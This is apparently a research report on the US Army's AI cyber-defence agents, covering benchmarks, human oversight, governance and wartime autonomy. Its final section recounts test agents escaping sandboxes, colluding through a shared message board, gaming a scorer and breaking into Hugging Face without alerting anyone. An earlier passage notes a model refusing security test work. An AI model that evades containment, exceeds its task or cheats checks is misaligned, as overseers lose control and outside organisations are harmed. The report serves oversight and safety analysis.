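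Other Army officials share Eubank's concern. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, warned companies interested in Project Griffin that the Army would object to a pilot that looked great but ended up costing too much. He asked them how they would keep token costs down, according to Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

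### Gabriel Nimbus and the tools on top of it

The Army's records are far too large for a model to read in full. DVIDS describes soldiers sifting through petabytes of data, and one petabyte is a million gigabytes. At about four characters per token, a petabyte of text is about 250 trillion tokens, which would cost $250 million to read at $1 per million tokens. An agent therefore needs a database that can search the records and return only the few relevant ones.

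The Army's main system for this is Gabriel Nimbus, a data platform used to defend networks, hunt for intruders and monitor users' activity. It is much older than the agents. *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber Data* (Buttrey, 2018) reported that ARCYBER's operators were already using it to examine network data. At a 2021 conference covered by AFCEA, an Army officer said the platform takes in raw records, enriches them and stores them for analysis. Enriching a record means adding context, such as which office owns the computer behind an address.

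The platform builds on an open-source system from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides networks and computing for the Pentagon. In recent years the Army has doubled the number of computers and other devices that send it logs almost immediately, according to AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*. Both agents and people need these logs to find intruders.

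ARCYBER was using this kind of data for AI before it set up Task Force Lexington. In an August 2025 speech, Eubank's predecessor, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, called the data her command collected from the Army network "ammunition" for about a dozen AI projects, some involving agents (FedTech, *TechNet Augusta*, 2025). By June 2026, the command had added NimbusAI and GuardianGPT to Gabriel Nimbus. NimbusAI is a workflow engine that carries out a series of analysis steps, and soldiers ask GuardianGPT questions.

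A soldier might ask which computers had contacted a suspicious address in the past three weeks. The tools would turn the question into a database search, run it and summarise the answer for a commander. The database would search billions of records using conventional software, and the language model would process only the question and a short list of results. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told DVIDS that NimbusAI lets soldiers concentrate on assessing "an already-identified threat" instead of searching for one. This means soldiers rely on the software to identify the right threats.

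Eubank has not said whether Task Force Lexington's agents use Gabriel Nimbus, but the Army would have little reason to give agents that hunt on its network anything else. If they do, they may be searching stored copies of the network's records, which is one way to reconcile Eubank's August and October accounts.

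## How well do AI agents do this kind of work?

The Army's only public figure on how well its agents perform comes from Ceder, who reported that an agent took two days to do work that had taken an analytic support officer six months. That makes the agent roughly 90 times as fast in calendar days, or roughly 60 times as fast if we count only the officer's 125 or so working days. Agents can also work through the night. If this one ran for all 48 hours and the officer worked about 1,000, it was about 20 times as fast per hour of work.

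To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know four more things:

- What the task was. The officer's six months may have included other duties, or weeks of waiting for access to data.
- How many mistakes the agent made, and how many the officer made.
- How long people spent checking the result. If an officer needed ten working days to check it, the job took twelve days in all, and the gain shrinks from 60 times to about ten.
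- How often the agent has done this. Eubank may have picked the best of twenty attempts.

Szewczyk and Ehrnstein call these officers "the apex of expertise within the Cyber Mission Force", and a large gain is believable for some of their work. An agent can write and test a program that searches huge collections of records in a few hours, but the program is only useful if it finds real intruders.

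Researchers outside the command have tested other agents on this kind of work, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. The results depend heavily on how much information the agent has when it starts.

### Hunting without a lead

Agents have scored worst at one of a protection team's main jobs, hunting for an intruder when no alarm has gone off. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records with recorded attacks mixed in. The agents had to find every malicious event and submit its exact time. The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average.

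To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack, such as stealing passwords. Opus 4.6 found at least half in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did so in none. Presumably some categories contain only a handful of events, so a model can reach half in several of them and still miss nearly all the events overall. No model passed a later run either, which covered 11 models and more than 880 hunts, each limited to 50 searches, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

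The 3.8% figure is a poor guide to how many intrusions an agent would miss. An agent that works out what the attacker did but flags only one of the forty records the attacker left gets very little credit, and a human analyst might not list all forty either. Stronger models have also come out since April. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* also reports that every model missed whole categories of attack, which is harder to explain away. Simbian, which created the benchmark, sells security software, so it gains if customers think a general-purpose model isn't enough.

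### Following a lead

Agents do much better when they start from an alert. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulated two companies and hid 74 kinds of attack among their ordinary logins, emails and file transfers. The smaller company produced about 600,000 events and the larger more than two million. An agent running on GPT-5.5 received a short alert, such as a notice that one employee had got a suspicious email, and could call the model up to 20 times to work out what had happened.

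Depending on their design, the agents found 82% to 88% of the attackers' traces, such as internet addresses and web domains. They did better than a fixed sequence of searches written by experts. But only 61% to 72% of the traces they reported belonged to the attack, so a base that blocked everything they reported could cut itself off from a supplier.

Tripling the amount of innocent activity that looked suspicious made almost no difference to the agents' results. They had more trouble with slow attacks and attacks through valid accounts. When criminals sent fake invoices over several weeks, the agents found between 37% and 76% of the events, depending on the agent's design. When employees downloaded files in bulk before resigning, the agents found between 50% and 66%. An intruder with a stolen password and plenty of time would pose a similar problem on an Army network.

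In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could prove what an intruder had done. They used published reports to reconstruct 56 intrusions by skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. They hid the intrusions in 16.4 million log records, of which less than 0.07% belonged to the attacks. Each agent began with three clues, two of them irrelevant.

The researchers ran eleven models on ten of the intrusions. On average, the agents found enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the attack actions that were provable from the logs, but their reports cited enough to prove only 25.0%. The choice of model made a large difference. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. Looking up only the three clues produced enough evidence for 16.4%. ARCYBER avoids the most capable commercial models, so its agents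 may be less accurate in long investigations than they could be.

Wang and colleagues also removed some of the logs. Records from individual computers were enough to prove 85.3% of the attack actions, while network traffic alone was enough for only 37.3%. An agent in the network analyst role would therefore need a host analyst's findings to reconstruct most of an intrusion.

When agents had only the computers' own records instead of complete logs, the share of actions they proved in their reports barely fell, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But over a third of the actions they had proved with complete logs were missing from the new reports, replaced by others, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. This matters for teams that move from base to base, because an agent that passes its tests on one network may overlook different things on the next, even if its average score barely changes.

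Agents score highest when someone asks them specific questions. In July 2025, the best model in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) earned 0.606 out of 1 on questions about an intrusion recorded in 57 tables of logs. A year later, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, taken from an old public competition. Claude Opus 4.8 won 93.9% of the points, but it won 50.0% even without access to the logs, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training.

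GPT-5.6 Terra's scores are better evidence of skill, because it scored 92.1% when it could search the logs and 18.4% when it couldn't. In a later run, the same model scored 77.9%. The researchers' account had gained a new status with OpenAI between the runs, but they could not tell whether that caused the lower score.

These tests differ too much to compare exactly, but the best agents scored over 90% on specific questions, about 80% when they started from clues, and under 4% when they had to find everything themselves. If the same pattern holds on Army networks, an agent team will depend heavily on people to decide where it should look.

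### Sorting alerts and stopping attacks

Security staff also have to decide which alerts to close and which to investigate, a job called alert triage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a network under attack. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts. The researchers tried five common ways of running a single model, and GPT-4.1 dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each one.

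The agents often took an empty search result to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they may have searched the wrong hour or computer. When searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Telling the model to review its own answer did more harm than good. One self-review method corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) had more encouraging results. GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly and also did well on real attacks. But 55 of the 135 alerts in that test (41%) were real attacks, compared with 0.01% of network alerts at a working security centre that Wang and colleagues cite.

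There is less evidence on what agents do after they find an intruder. *SecRespond* (2026) describes a test close to a host analyst's job, in which an agent examines a disk copy from a hacked cloud computer and writes an incident report. Another language model grades the report against a checklist, so the scores are reliable only if that model grades accurately.

In *BlueSTAR* (2026), researchers let software defend working test networks that included industrial equipment. Fixed rules handled obvious threats, and a language model handled cases that required combining clues from several computers. The model contained attacks that the rules could not, but it needed ordinary programs to pick suspicious signs out of the raw logs first. This suggests that the Army's data platform will matter as much to its agents as the language model they use.

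### One agent or a team of agents

ARCYBER's plan assumes that a team of specialised agents is worth building. Tsegai and colleagues built such a team, called AIDA, and their results seem at first to support this assumption. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict on each alert. A critic then argues against the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A judge makes the decision, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

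The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested it on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| Agents in the system | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and critic | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
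| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator agent alone caught as many attack alerts as the full team. Adding the other two agents prevented four false alarms but raised token use more than fivefold, and the overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Most of AIDA's improvement over the five earlier methods therefore seems to come from clearer instructions and better records of the evidence, which a single agent can also have.

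AIDA's main test was also fairly easy, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of a web server. AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scan and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. These samples are too small to prove a weakness, but alerts about administrator rights are the kind a protection team most needs to catch.

One result supports ARCYBER's choice of models. When it ran the full system, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts with one false alarm, the same as GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, caught only five. The Army may be able to sort alerts cheaply if it tests several models before choosing one.

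Amouyal and colleagues tested a team of agents more like a Cyber Protection Team. A coordinator gave tasks to specialists in areas such as individual computers, user accounts and email, and each specialist had only the tools for its own area. The team's scores fell in the same range as those of the four single-agent designs. The researchers also ran three designs on other models, but their text and table are inconsistent about whether one of these was a team, so those results can't be used to compare teams with single agents.

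Neither study used a network as large as the Army's or a mission that lasted weeks, where searching many places at once would matter more. ARCYBER may also have reasons other than accuracy for using a team, such as giving each agent access to fewer systems.

### Comparisons with human professionals

A score of 80% could be better or worse than a human team would get. Amouyal and colleagues are still working on a comparison with people. Tsegai and colleagues compare their system only with other AI methods, although they cite studies in which overloaded analysts missed attacks. Eubank's two-day claim is one of the few direct comparisons between an agent and a professional in this field, which is another reason to want more details about it.

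Two field studies examine people working with an agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) measures how Microsoft's agent changes the productivity of professional analysts sorting emails that users had reported as suspicious. It also examines how many attacks would be missed if people stopped checking the emails that the agent labels harmless. ARCYBER will face the same question when it considers letting agents work alone.

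For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's security centre, where they built an AI assistant and watched analysts use it on live cases. The analysts, mostly students, relied on their knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. Visiting protection teams start without such knowledge of the bases they visit, so they may have less of an advantage over agents than a base's own staff would.

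### Why skill at attack does not carry over

AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but that is weak evidence that they can defend a network. An attacking agent can usually tell whether an attempt to break in has succeeded, so it can try something else if the attempt fails. In Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues used, an agent wins by finding a hidden piece of text and has three chances to submit it.

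A defender gets much less feedback than an attacker. If an agent searches for signs of stolen passwords and finds none, there may be no intruder, or the intruder may have got in another way or deleted the records. Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's chief executive and one of the benchmark's creators, told MSSP Alert that a defender has "partial trails of the attacker at best". Attackers also need only one way in, while a defender who removes four of an intruder's five hidden programs still has an intruder on the network.

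On a real network, nobody knows for certain whether there are intruders to find. If a protection team finds nothing after four weeks, the network may be clean or the team may have missed everything. This makes agents harder to train and test. Task Force Lexington's trainers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they are least likely to notice a missed intruder.

Kassianik and colleagues also raised the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per task to pay for more computing power. Claude Opus 4.8 then solved 18.8 percentage points more of the hacking puzzles but gained only 2.6 points on the defensive questions. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points in attack and nothing in defence. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining 2.6 points in attack and 6.9 in defence. The researchers think defence depends more on choosing the right searches than on making more of them.

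Commercial models can also refuse the work. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts at the hacking puzzles and in 5 of its 93 attempts at the defensive questions. An exploitation analyst agent that refused to imitate an intruder would leave that part of the team's work undone. This is a practical reason to avoid frontier models, though Eubank has not mentioned it as one.

### What Army researchers consider unsolved

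Four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point, list the field's open problems in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed the field in weekly discussions over three months and consulted anonymous experts. The paper gives their own opinions, not Army policy. They think autonomous defence has further to go than autonomous attack, because a person who directs an attack can make up for an agent's weaknesses, while a defensive agent has to work continuously on a network that keeps changing.

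They are most concerned about the gap between practice networks and real ones. Many simulators show an agent the complete state of the network, but real sensors miss things, send false signals and report late. ARCYBER's sandbox is therefore a good test only if its sensors have the same faults as those on the live network.

The researchers also worry about agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent typically has a fixed list of things it can observe and do, so it may need retraining for a network of a different size or a new defensive tool. People also find it hard to see why the agent chose an action, which makes it hard for an officer to decide whether to let it disconnect a server, for example.

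Fixed lists are probably less of a problem for ARCYBER's agents, because a language model can read a description of a new tool or network. But language models make other mistakes. *ARENA* (2026) lists inventing internet addresses that aren't in the data, proposing actions on computers outside the agent's authority, and isolating an important server before anyone has collected evidence from it.

Dotterrer and colleagues want training environments adjusted to match data from real networks, but using that data raises questions of secrecy and privacy. ARCYBER may be ahead of outside researchers here because it already collects such data from the Army's network. Dotterrer and colleagues also want controlled studies and comparisons with human professionals, since a benchmark can make an agent look better or worse than it would be in practice.

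The agenda forecasts that, in the near term, agents will help with searching and analysing data. Those tasks make up much of the work in the roles ARCYBER has named, so the agenda is compatible with a closely supervised team of agents, but it gives little support for letting such a team defend a network alone.

### A test that would settle it

The Army could answer most of these questions on a cyber range, a closed copy of a network where teams practise. It would run the same missions with a human team, a mixed team and an all-agent team under human leaders. It should also test a single agent with all the team's tools, because there is little evidence that agents work better in teams.

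People should play the attackers and change their methods when the defenders respond. The intrusions should be new, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Some missions should have no intruder, because otherwise a team that always raised the alarm would score well. The Army would also need many missions, because if one team found the intruder in eight missions out of ten and another in six, the difference could easily be luck.

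The scoring would need to cover four things:

- *Detection*: how many of the intruder's hiding places the team found, and how quickly.
- *False alarms*: how many innocent computers, accounts and addresses it reported.
- *Damage*: what the intruder stole or broke, plus any disruption the team caused. The measure in *BlueSTAR* already combines the attacker's reach with the harm done by the defence, and gives more weight to the systems that matter most.
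- *Staff hours*: all the time people spent on the mission, including preparing the agents, checking their findings and correcting them.

Staff hours would show whether agents ease the Army's shortage of people. In a five-day mission with eight-hour days, a full human team of 39 would work 1,560 hours. An all-agent team that kept only seven human leaders would need 280 staff hours. If it also needed ten analysts to check the agents' work, the total would rise to 680. The agents would still save over half of the staff time, provided they found as many intruders as the human team and did no more damage. ARCYBER could publish these totals without revealing which intrusions its agents had missed.

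## How do people oversee the agents, and who decides when one may work alone?

The number of staff hours an agent team saves depends largely on how closely people have to supervise it. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, actions don't need approval, but a person watches and can step in.

### Isolating an infected computer

Suppose an agent concludes that an intruder controls a laptop in a base's personnel office. The agent plans to isolate the laptop, which means cutting it off from the network so the intruder can't use it to reach other machines.

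With a person in the loop, the agent sends an analyst its evidence and asks permission to act, for example to disconnect a laptop that an intruder is using. The analyst reads the evidence, may phone the office, and approves or refuses. If the analyst is away, the laptop stays connected and the intruder keeps working.

With a person on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop within seconds and notifies the analyst, who can reconnect it. If the agent was wrong and the analyst is at lunch, a healthy laptop stays disconnected and its user in the personnel office can't work.

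The main difference is what happens when nobody responds. There are also arrangements in between, such as having the agent announce that it will isolate the laptop in five minutes unless someone objects.

The time people spend on approvals also depends on what counts as an action. An agent may run dozens of searches before it proposes a change. Suppose nine agents, the size of a human squad, each run 200 searches a day. If a person spent one minute approving each search, the approvals would take 30 hours a day, or nearly four analysts' full shifts. If people approved only changes to the network, and each agent proposed two a day, the approvals would take three hours at ten minutes each. Eubank has not said whether "in the loop" means approving every search or only the changes.

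If people verify every action, they lose the speed they wanted from the agents, but if they verify too rarely, errors build up unnoticed. Dotterrer and colleagues describe this trade-off when discussing attack, but it applies equally to defence. Agents could flag their least certain decisions for people to check, though the researchers consider this an open design problem.

*The Authority Gap*, published by the security industry association ASIS International, argues that human approval is the wrong goal because people can't audit reasoning at machine speed and end up as a "rubber stamp". It recommends on-the-loop oversight instead, in which a person monitors the agent and can interrupt it. The argument is convincing for an analyst who faces a 10,000-line log, but less so for one who has to judge a single laptop from a page of evidence. On-the-loop oversight also has a similar weakness, because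 a person who can't follow an agent's work well enough to approve it may not know when to interrupt it.

### How ARCYBER supervises its agents

Eubank says ARCYBER treats each agent like a junior member of staff. Lawrence quotes him as saying it is "only allowed to do so much", and people correct its work before the next task. The daily check-ins and governance board that Ceder describes are meant to show when an agent is ready to do a task unsupervised.

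If an agent really can do six months of an officer's work in two days, it does about three months of work between daily check-ins. Supervisors would need to check on it much more often, or limit what it can do in a day, to catch a mistake as early as they would catch a junior analyst's.

The comparison with junior staff has other limits. A sergeant can decide analyst by analyst whom to trust to isolate laptops, but if the board approves an agent, the command can run fifty copies of it, all with the same faults. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research showing that people forgive a human colleague more readily than an AI one, and that the usual ways of repairing trust work much less well for AI. Supervisors might therefore stop using an agent after one bad error, even if it is still better than the alternative.

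Ceder's article is the only public account of the governance board. In Ceder's paraphrase, the board decides whether an agent may continue a task "without human intervention" or may "work unsupervised", which mean the same thing. Presumably the board decides whether an agent works with a person or without one. Read literally, the paraphrase also implies that some agents already work without human intervention, which Eubank denies in the same article.

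It is unclear how the board relates to the daily meetings that Eubank described in August. At those meetings, according to DefenseScoop, he and his staff choose the guardrails and ask whether a particular risk is one "that a human should be answering" or one that an agent could answer. The daily group may be the board under another name, or it may prepare cases for the board to decide.

### What Eubank said in August and in October

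Eubank's two main descriptions of the oversight, eight weeks apart, are similar but don't quite match.

| Question | August 19 | October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| How do people control the agents? | They are "in and on the loop" every day | "All work right now" is human-in-the-loop |
| Who is responsible for risk? | People are, for all of it, and no agent may assume risk | No direct statement reported |
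| What happens next? | Staff decide which risks an agent could answer | The command reduces guardrails step by step and decides what agents may do on their own |

In both August and October, Eubank said that agents did not yet have independence and that the command was working out when to grant it. The accounts from the two months disagree about whether people were "on the loop" for some actions, meaning that they watched those actions without having to approve them first. If some actions went ahead this way in August, none should have by October.

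ARCYBER may have tightened its rules in between. It would have had good reason to, because agents from AI companies had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. But those incidents were already public when Eubank spoke in August, so they don't explain the change by themselves. It would also be odd for a command to talk so much about loosening its rules while tightening them.

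Eubank was more likely using the terms loosely. In August, AFCEA quoted him saying that people were in and on the loop "as we operate, defend and attack", which could describe the whole command's work rather than the agents' permissions. In October, he may have used "human-in-the-loop" to mean only that a person is always involved. If so, we can't tell from his statements whether an agent has to wait for a person's approval before it isolates a laptop.

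Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of ARCYBER's parent command, U.S. Cyber Command, told Axios in April that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". That statement does not rule out on-the-loop control.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

In a military command, accepting a risk is a formal decision. An officer with the necessary authority considers what could go wrong, judges that the mission is worth the risk and answers for the result. More serious risks go to more senior officers. For example, a commander who leaves an infected server running to learn more about an intruder accepts the risk that the intruder will steal more data.

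An officer who makes that decision badly may have to explain it to an investigation, and may lose the command or face a court-martial. These risks give the officer a reason to be careful. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, so if the Army switches it off or retrains it, that only repairs a tool. An agent can explain what it did, but the explanation may not match the process that led to the action.

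Someone else therefore has to answer for it, and it may be hard to say who. For example, an agent might isolate a healthy server and delay a shipment of medical supplies. The supervisor might have missed the notification among 200 that morning. The board might have approved the agent for servers of that kind, and Task Force Lexington might have written the instruction that the agent misapplied. Each could reasonably blame another. Dotterrer and colleagues list responsibility for autonomous actions among the problems that current rules don't address.

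Eubank's phrase about agents that "assume risk on their own behalf" is therefore misleading if taken literally. But a commander can accept the risk of a whole class of actions in advance, much as a standing order lets a guard close a gate without calling headquarters. To keep responsibility clear, a standing order for an agent would have to name the officer who accepts the risk, the actions and networks it covers, and its expiry date.

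### Loosening the guardrails

Eubank told the October meeting that "as they get trained and learn, we open the framework up", but he has not published the steps. For comparison, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a National Defense University essay that gives its authors' own views, sets out five levels of autonomy. The examples below apply those levels to the infected laptop.

| Level | What the agent could do | What people do |
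|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gather signs of infection and make a recommendation | Interpret the evidence and decide |
| 2. Advisory | Rank the options, such as isolating the laptop or watching it | Question the ranking and decide |
| 3. Supervisory | Isolate laptops within set limits | Watch, step in and hold regular reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Choose and carry out its own response within a defined mission | Set the limits and authorise the mission beforehand |
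| 5. High | Adapt its actions across a whole network | Test the system and set policy before it is in use |

Some of ARCYBER's existing tools fit the lower levels. According to DVIDS, NimbusAI alerts a soldier to a threat, and the soldier decides how to intercept it. On-the-loop control begins at the third level. No level covers an agent that acts once a person has approved, which is the arrangement Eubank says he has now.

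At the first two levels, a person decides about each laptop. At the fourth, the board has already made the important decision by the time the agent finds the laptop, so its rules matter more than the analyst on duty. Annett and Giordano also argue that autonomy is most dangerous when people watch passively and nobody is clearly responsible. They want mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, outputs that people can understand and decision logs that others can audit.

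They don't explain what an agent should have to prove before it moves up a level. ARCYBER's practice of deciding task by task seems better in one respect, because an agent could be at the third level for office laptops and at the first for the server that controls everyone's passwords. But that practice still needs a standard of proof, and an agent's clean record is weaker evidence than it appears.

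If the board let an agent isolate laptops alone after 100 correct decisions in a row, an agent that is wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of qualifying (0.97^100). If that agent then isolated 50 laptops a day, it would cut off about three healthy ones every two days. If the board required 1,000 correct decisions instead, an agent with the same 5% chance of qualifying would be wrong about 0.3% of the time and would cut off about one healthy laptop a week. Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed is likewise stronger evidence the more chances the agents have had to stray.

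These calculations are also valid only if future cases resemble past ones and nobody has changed the agent. Retraining an agent after a mistake partly changes it, so some of its earlier record no longer applies.

In-the-loop control is a good way to collect the evidence for deciding when an agent may work alone. Each time an analyst approves or refuses a request, the command learns whether a person agrees with the agent, and it can check later who was right. Dotterrer and colleagues note that good rules require operating experience, but organisations hesitate to deploy agents without good rules. In-the-loop control would partly solve this problem, but only if the analysts examine the requests, because if they approve everything, the agent's record will look perfect even if it made mistakes.

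A stricter approach would limit an agent's powers however good its record is. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend the "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline under which an agent should not have private data, content from untrusted sources and the power to take consequential actions all at once. An agent that hunts on an Army network already has the first two, because the logs contain private data and some text from attackers. Under this rule, it shouldn't also be able to isolate computers on its own. ARCYBER could give that power to a separate program that never reads the raw logs and accepts only a few fixed requests.

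### More autonomy in war than in peace

The Army is also considering whether the right amount of autonomy depends on the situation. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a press call after an April 2026 wargame with technology companies. On the call, Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether people should be less involved during a conflict, when there might be "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Eubank said he had told his team to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like, but neither he nor Pugh has published one.

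On such a continuum, an analyst might approve every isolation in peacetime. In a crisis, agents might isolate office laptops immediately while analysts watched. In war, the agents might also isolate servers, with a commander's advance permission.

The argument for the continuum is that attacks can move faster than people can approve responses. If an enemy broke into 200 computers at once and one analyst needed three minutes for each decision, the analyst would need ten hours to get through them all. Ten analysts could finish in an hour, but even that could be too long. Eubank told reporters on the same call that it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster, and he warned in Axios that the Army would fall further behind if AI only augmented people.

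Recent attacks support part of this argument. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, reports many incidents in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and reach more targets, including federal agencies. But CISA found that these attackers use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses as before. Its advice includes taking systems off the public internet, patching the worst flaws first and limiting each account's permissions. A network owner can take these steps before an attack, without letting an agent act alone during one.

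The argument against the continuum is that it would give agents the most freedom when their errors would do the most harm and when conditions least resemble their tests. In war, units move, new devices join the network and people use emergency accounts, so a lot of legitimate activity looks suspicious. A capable enemy would also save new methods for wartime. Agents that had qualified on peacetime traffic could cut off a headquarters during a battle, and analysts would have less time to notice.

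A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an analyst would always make the right decision, but too slowly. If the agent waits and the computer is infected, the delay does damage *D*. If the agent acts at once and the computer is healthy, the disruption does damage *E*. If the probability of infection is *p*, acting at once is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which means when *p* is greater than *E* / (*D* + *E*).

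In peacetime, *D* might be 1 and *E* might be 4, so the agent should act alone only when it is more than 80% sure. If war raises *D* to 8 and leaves *E* unchanged, the threshold falls to 33%, and the supporters of the continuum are right. But if the computer now directs ammunition deliveries, *E* might rise to 32, which puts the threshold back at 80%. The agent's estimate of *p* may also be less accurate than in peacetime. War therefore justifies more autonomy for computers that the Army can easily spare and that an intruder could use to do a lot of harm, but not for every computer.

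Annett and Giordano's advice contains the same conflict. They recommend deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. A cyber attack in wartime meets both conditions, and they don't say which recommendation should take priority.

The Army would also have to decide who moves the command along the continuum and when it moves back. Adversaries attack military networks every day, so a conflict in cyberspace may have no clear start or end. In the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), Eubank distinguishes "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed". Organizational speed could be the slowest. If a board needs a week to approve a new permission, it can't do so during an attack, so the Army would have to have wartime permissions ready beforehand.

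The safest version of the idea would limit agents in war to the kinds of action they had already taken alone in peacetime, though they could isolate more computers. This may be less freedom than Pugh and Eubank have in mind, but commanders would have some evidence about the risk they were accepting.

In August, Pugh said that agents in Project Griffin, the Army's separate pilot in automated defence, would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) reports that the Army wants the Project Griffin system to have a master kill switch and an undo function. ARCYBER has not said whether Task Force Lexington's agents have either.

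### What ARCYBER has not disclosed about the board

Four things about the governance board would matter most to an outsider, and none of them is public.

- *Its members.* If Task Force Lexington has a vote, the people who build the agents help to judge them. INFORMS (2026), a professional association for operations research, published an article arguing that a company's executives must set the limits themselves and can't leave this to the builders. A military board would also benefit from someone who represents the owners of the networks, since they suffer when an agent disconnects the wrong machine.
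- *Its criteria.* Eubank has not said how many cases an agent must handle, what error rate is acceptable, or whether permission earned on one base's network applies at another.
- *How it withdraws permission.* An analyst on duty might be able to suspend an agent at once, or might have to wait for the board to meet. It is also unclear whether a mistake by one copy suspends all the others, and whether an agent loses its permission when it retrains.
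- *Outside review.* ARCYBER has not named anyone outside the command who examines the board's decisions. Eubank wants agents to take on more work, and his own headquarters decides when they are ready. An independent reviewer with access to the agents' logs could check those decisions without making the Army's weaknesses public.

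## What could go wrong, and would supervisors notice?

An AI agent on the Army's network could exceed its orders, fall under an adversary's influence, or make an ordinary mistake too quickly for anyone to stop it. Supervisors are most likely to notice a failure with a visible effect, such as a disconnected server, and least likely to notice when an agent wrongly reports that nothing is happening, because most of its correct reports look the same.

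ARCYBER has not reported any of these failures, so the evidence comes from elsewhere. Army officials cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test without being told to. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber tools, called it a "reality check" in August, Lawrence reported.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

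OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes and meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

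The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Most had already got the hidden text by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it, so they attacked Hugging Face to find out more about the scorer. The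 attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they hadn't looked for one.

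ARCYBER's agents are probably much less likely to behave like this. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and most of the attack came from a very capable model that it never intended to release. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. ARCYBER's agents also have people watching them.

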